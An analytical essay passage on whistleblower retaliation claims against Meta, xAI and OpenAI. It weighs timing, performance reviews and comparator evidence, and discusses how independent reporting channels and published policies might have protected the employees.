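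A short gap between a report and a dismissal suggests a connection, but the length of the gap depends on which report counts. Meta kept Baig for more than two years after the October 2022 meeting, which weakens the idea that it fired him over what he said there. It dismissed him soon after he told Zuckerberg about his report to the SEC. The court's distinction between protected and unprotected reports therefore affects which gap matters. If only his reports about misleading investors are protected, he has to link his dismissal to those. He could still argue that the poor assessments he received between the meeting and his dismissal were part of the same retaliation.

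Kim relies on the timing of his dismissal, which came shortly before his presentation was due. He had complained before, so xAI can ask why Ba would wait until September to punish him. Kim would presumably answer that the presentation would have reached leaders who might have overruled Ba. Section 1102.5 also forbids an employer to punish someone because it believes the person *may* disclose a violation, so the presentation could matter even though he never gave it. A calendar invitation could show when he scheduled it and whether Ba knew about it. If xAI has messages showing that Ba had decided to dismiss him weeks before anyone planned the presentation, the timing would be much weaker evidence.

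The most useful dates in Beiermeister's case are not public. OpenAI's account would be more believable if the colleague complained about her before she opposed adult mode, and less believable if managers began looking for complaints after she objected. Her dismissal shortly before the launch proves little, because technology companies often have a launch coming up, and an executive who writes the product rules will often have objected to what is being launched.

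Earlier performance reviews can show whether an employer's opinion of a worker changed after a report. Baig's reviews are hard to interpret because Meta says he performed poorly, while he says his managers lowered his assessments to punish him. A court would need to compare the reviews with his work and with the opinions of people who didn't know about his reports. A sharp drop a few weeks after the October 2022 meeting, with no missed project or other new problem, would support his account, while problems that several reviewers described before the meeting would favour Meta.

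In July 2026, Senator Grassley's office received a letter alleging that Meta had dismissed two other workers after they cooperated with his office and the Senate Judiciary Committee. Grassley wrote to Meta that both had "consistently received exemplary performance evaluations" and invited the company to correct him if it disagreed. The allegation is anonymous and unproven, and it doesn't show why Meta dismissed Baig. If the two workers did receive such evaluations, Meta would have difficulty blaming their dismissals on poor work.

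Kim's promotion supports his case a little, but he received it months after joining in 2024, and a good employee can become a poor manager within a year. Praise for Beiermeister's work matters even less, because OpenAI agrees that her contributions were valuable and good work doesn't rebut an accusation of discrimination.

Comparing workers with their colleagues can also help. Several other OpenAI employees raised concerns about adult mode, and members of the company's advisory council on well-being urged it to reconsider. If they suffered no harm, OpenAI probably didn't dismiss people for opposition alone, although a vice president's opposition may have been a greater obstacle than a researcher's. OpenAI's treatment of other managers it found to have discriminated would be more revealing. If it usually gave them a warning or training for similar conduct, it would have to explain why it dismissed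 Beiermeister.

Comparing a dismissed whistleblower with others in the same category can mislead if retaliation put the whistleblower in that category. Suppose Meta dismissed 30 managers with the same low rating, and 28 of them had never reported anything. That would suggest that Meta applied its rule evenly. But if Baig's managers gave him the rating because he had complained, his dismissal would still result from retaliation. The useful comparison would then be with managers who did similar work and received higher ratings.

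### What a published policy could have changed

All three employees seem to have had someone to tell about their concerns. Baig wrote to the chief executive, Kim spoke to executives, and Beiermeister was an executive herself. But none of them seems to have had someone to tell who was independent of the people they criticised.

Baig needed someone outside both WhatsApp's management and Meta's central security team, which he accused of falsifying reports. Sarbanes-Oxley requires the audit committees of listed companies to accept confidential, anonymous complaints from employees, but only about accounting, internal accounting controls and auditing. A company's policy could let employees use the same channel to report serious security failures. An investigator reporting to that committee could have checked the 1,500 engineers' access without first deciding whether it amounted to securities fraud.

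A dated record would have helped Baig mainly to establish who knew about his reports. If a policy requires the company to log each report and everyone who receives it, a worker can later ask the court to order the company to produce the log. However, a confidential system is meant to keep the reporter's managers from learning about the report. This makes retaliation less likely, but if the managers find out informally, the reporter has more trouble proving that they knew. The policy could reduce this problem by requiring managers to declare in writing, before they dismiss anyone, whether they know or suspect that the person has made a report.

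Kim's dismissal stopped his presentation, but if he had filed his findings with an independent recipient outside Ba's control, the leadership might still have received them. Publishing xAI's internal policy would have shown outsiders that it explicitly covered only violations of laws and regulations, but it would not have given Kim a better place to report an untested model.

If Ba decided to fire him as the presentation approached, a check for retaliation some weeks after his report would also have come too late. He would have needed a rule that nobody may dismiss a worker with an open report until an independent person has reviewed the reasons. The reviewer could still approve a justified dismissal in a day. A single early check would have done little for Baig, who describes two years of gradual pressure. Someone would have had to compare his ratings, duties and projects before and after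 his reports, and repeat this for at least a year.

OpenAI had already published a policy, and the October 2024 version was probably in force when Beiermeister left. That version sent concerns about product launches to the teams responsible for the subject, so an objection to adult mode might have gone to the people working on it, perhaps including her own team. She could have reported the child exploitation concern separately as a possible breach of law. A dated report would now show what she had objected to and whether she had done so before anyone accused her of discrimination.

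OpenAI also had obligations to her male colleague. If he complained about discrimination, the policy's ban on retaliation protected him too, and the company could not ignore his complaint just because the person he accused had opposed a launch. The fair course would have been to give the complaint to an investigator with no stake in adult mode and to let that investigator see any concerns she had raised. The January 2026 policy promises a check for conflicts of interest before a misconduct investigation, but none of its published steps requires anyone to check whether the accused person has recently raised concerns.
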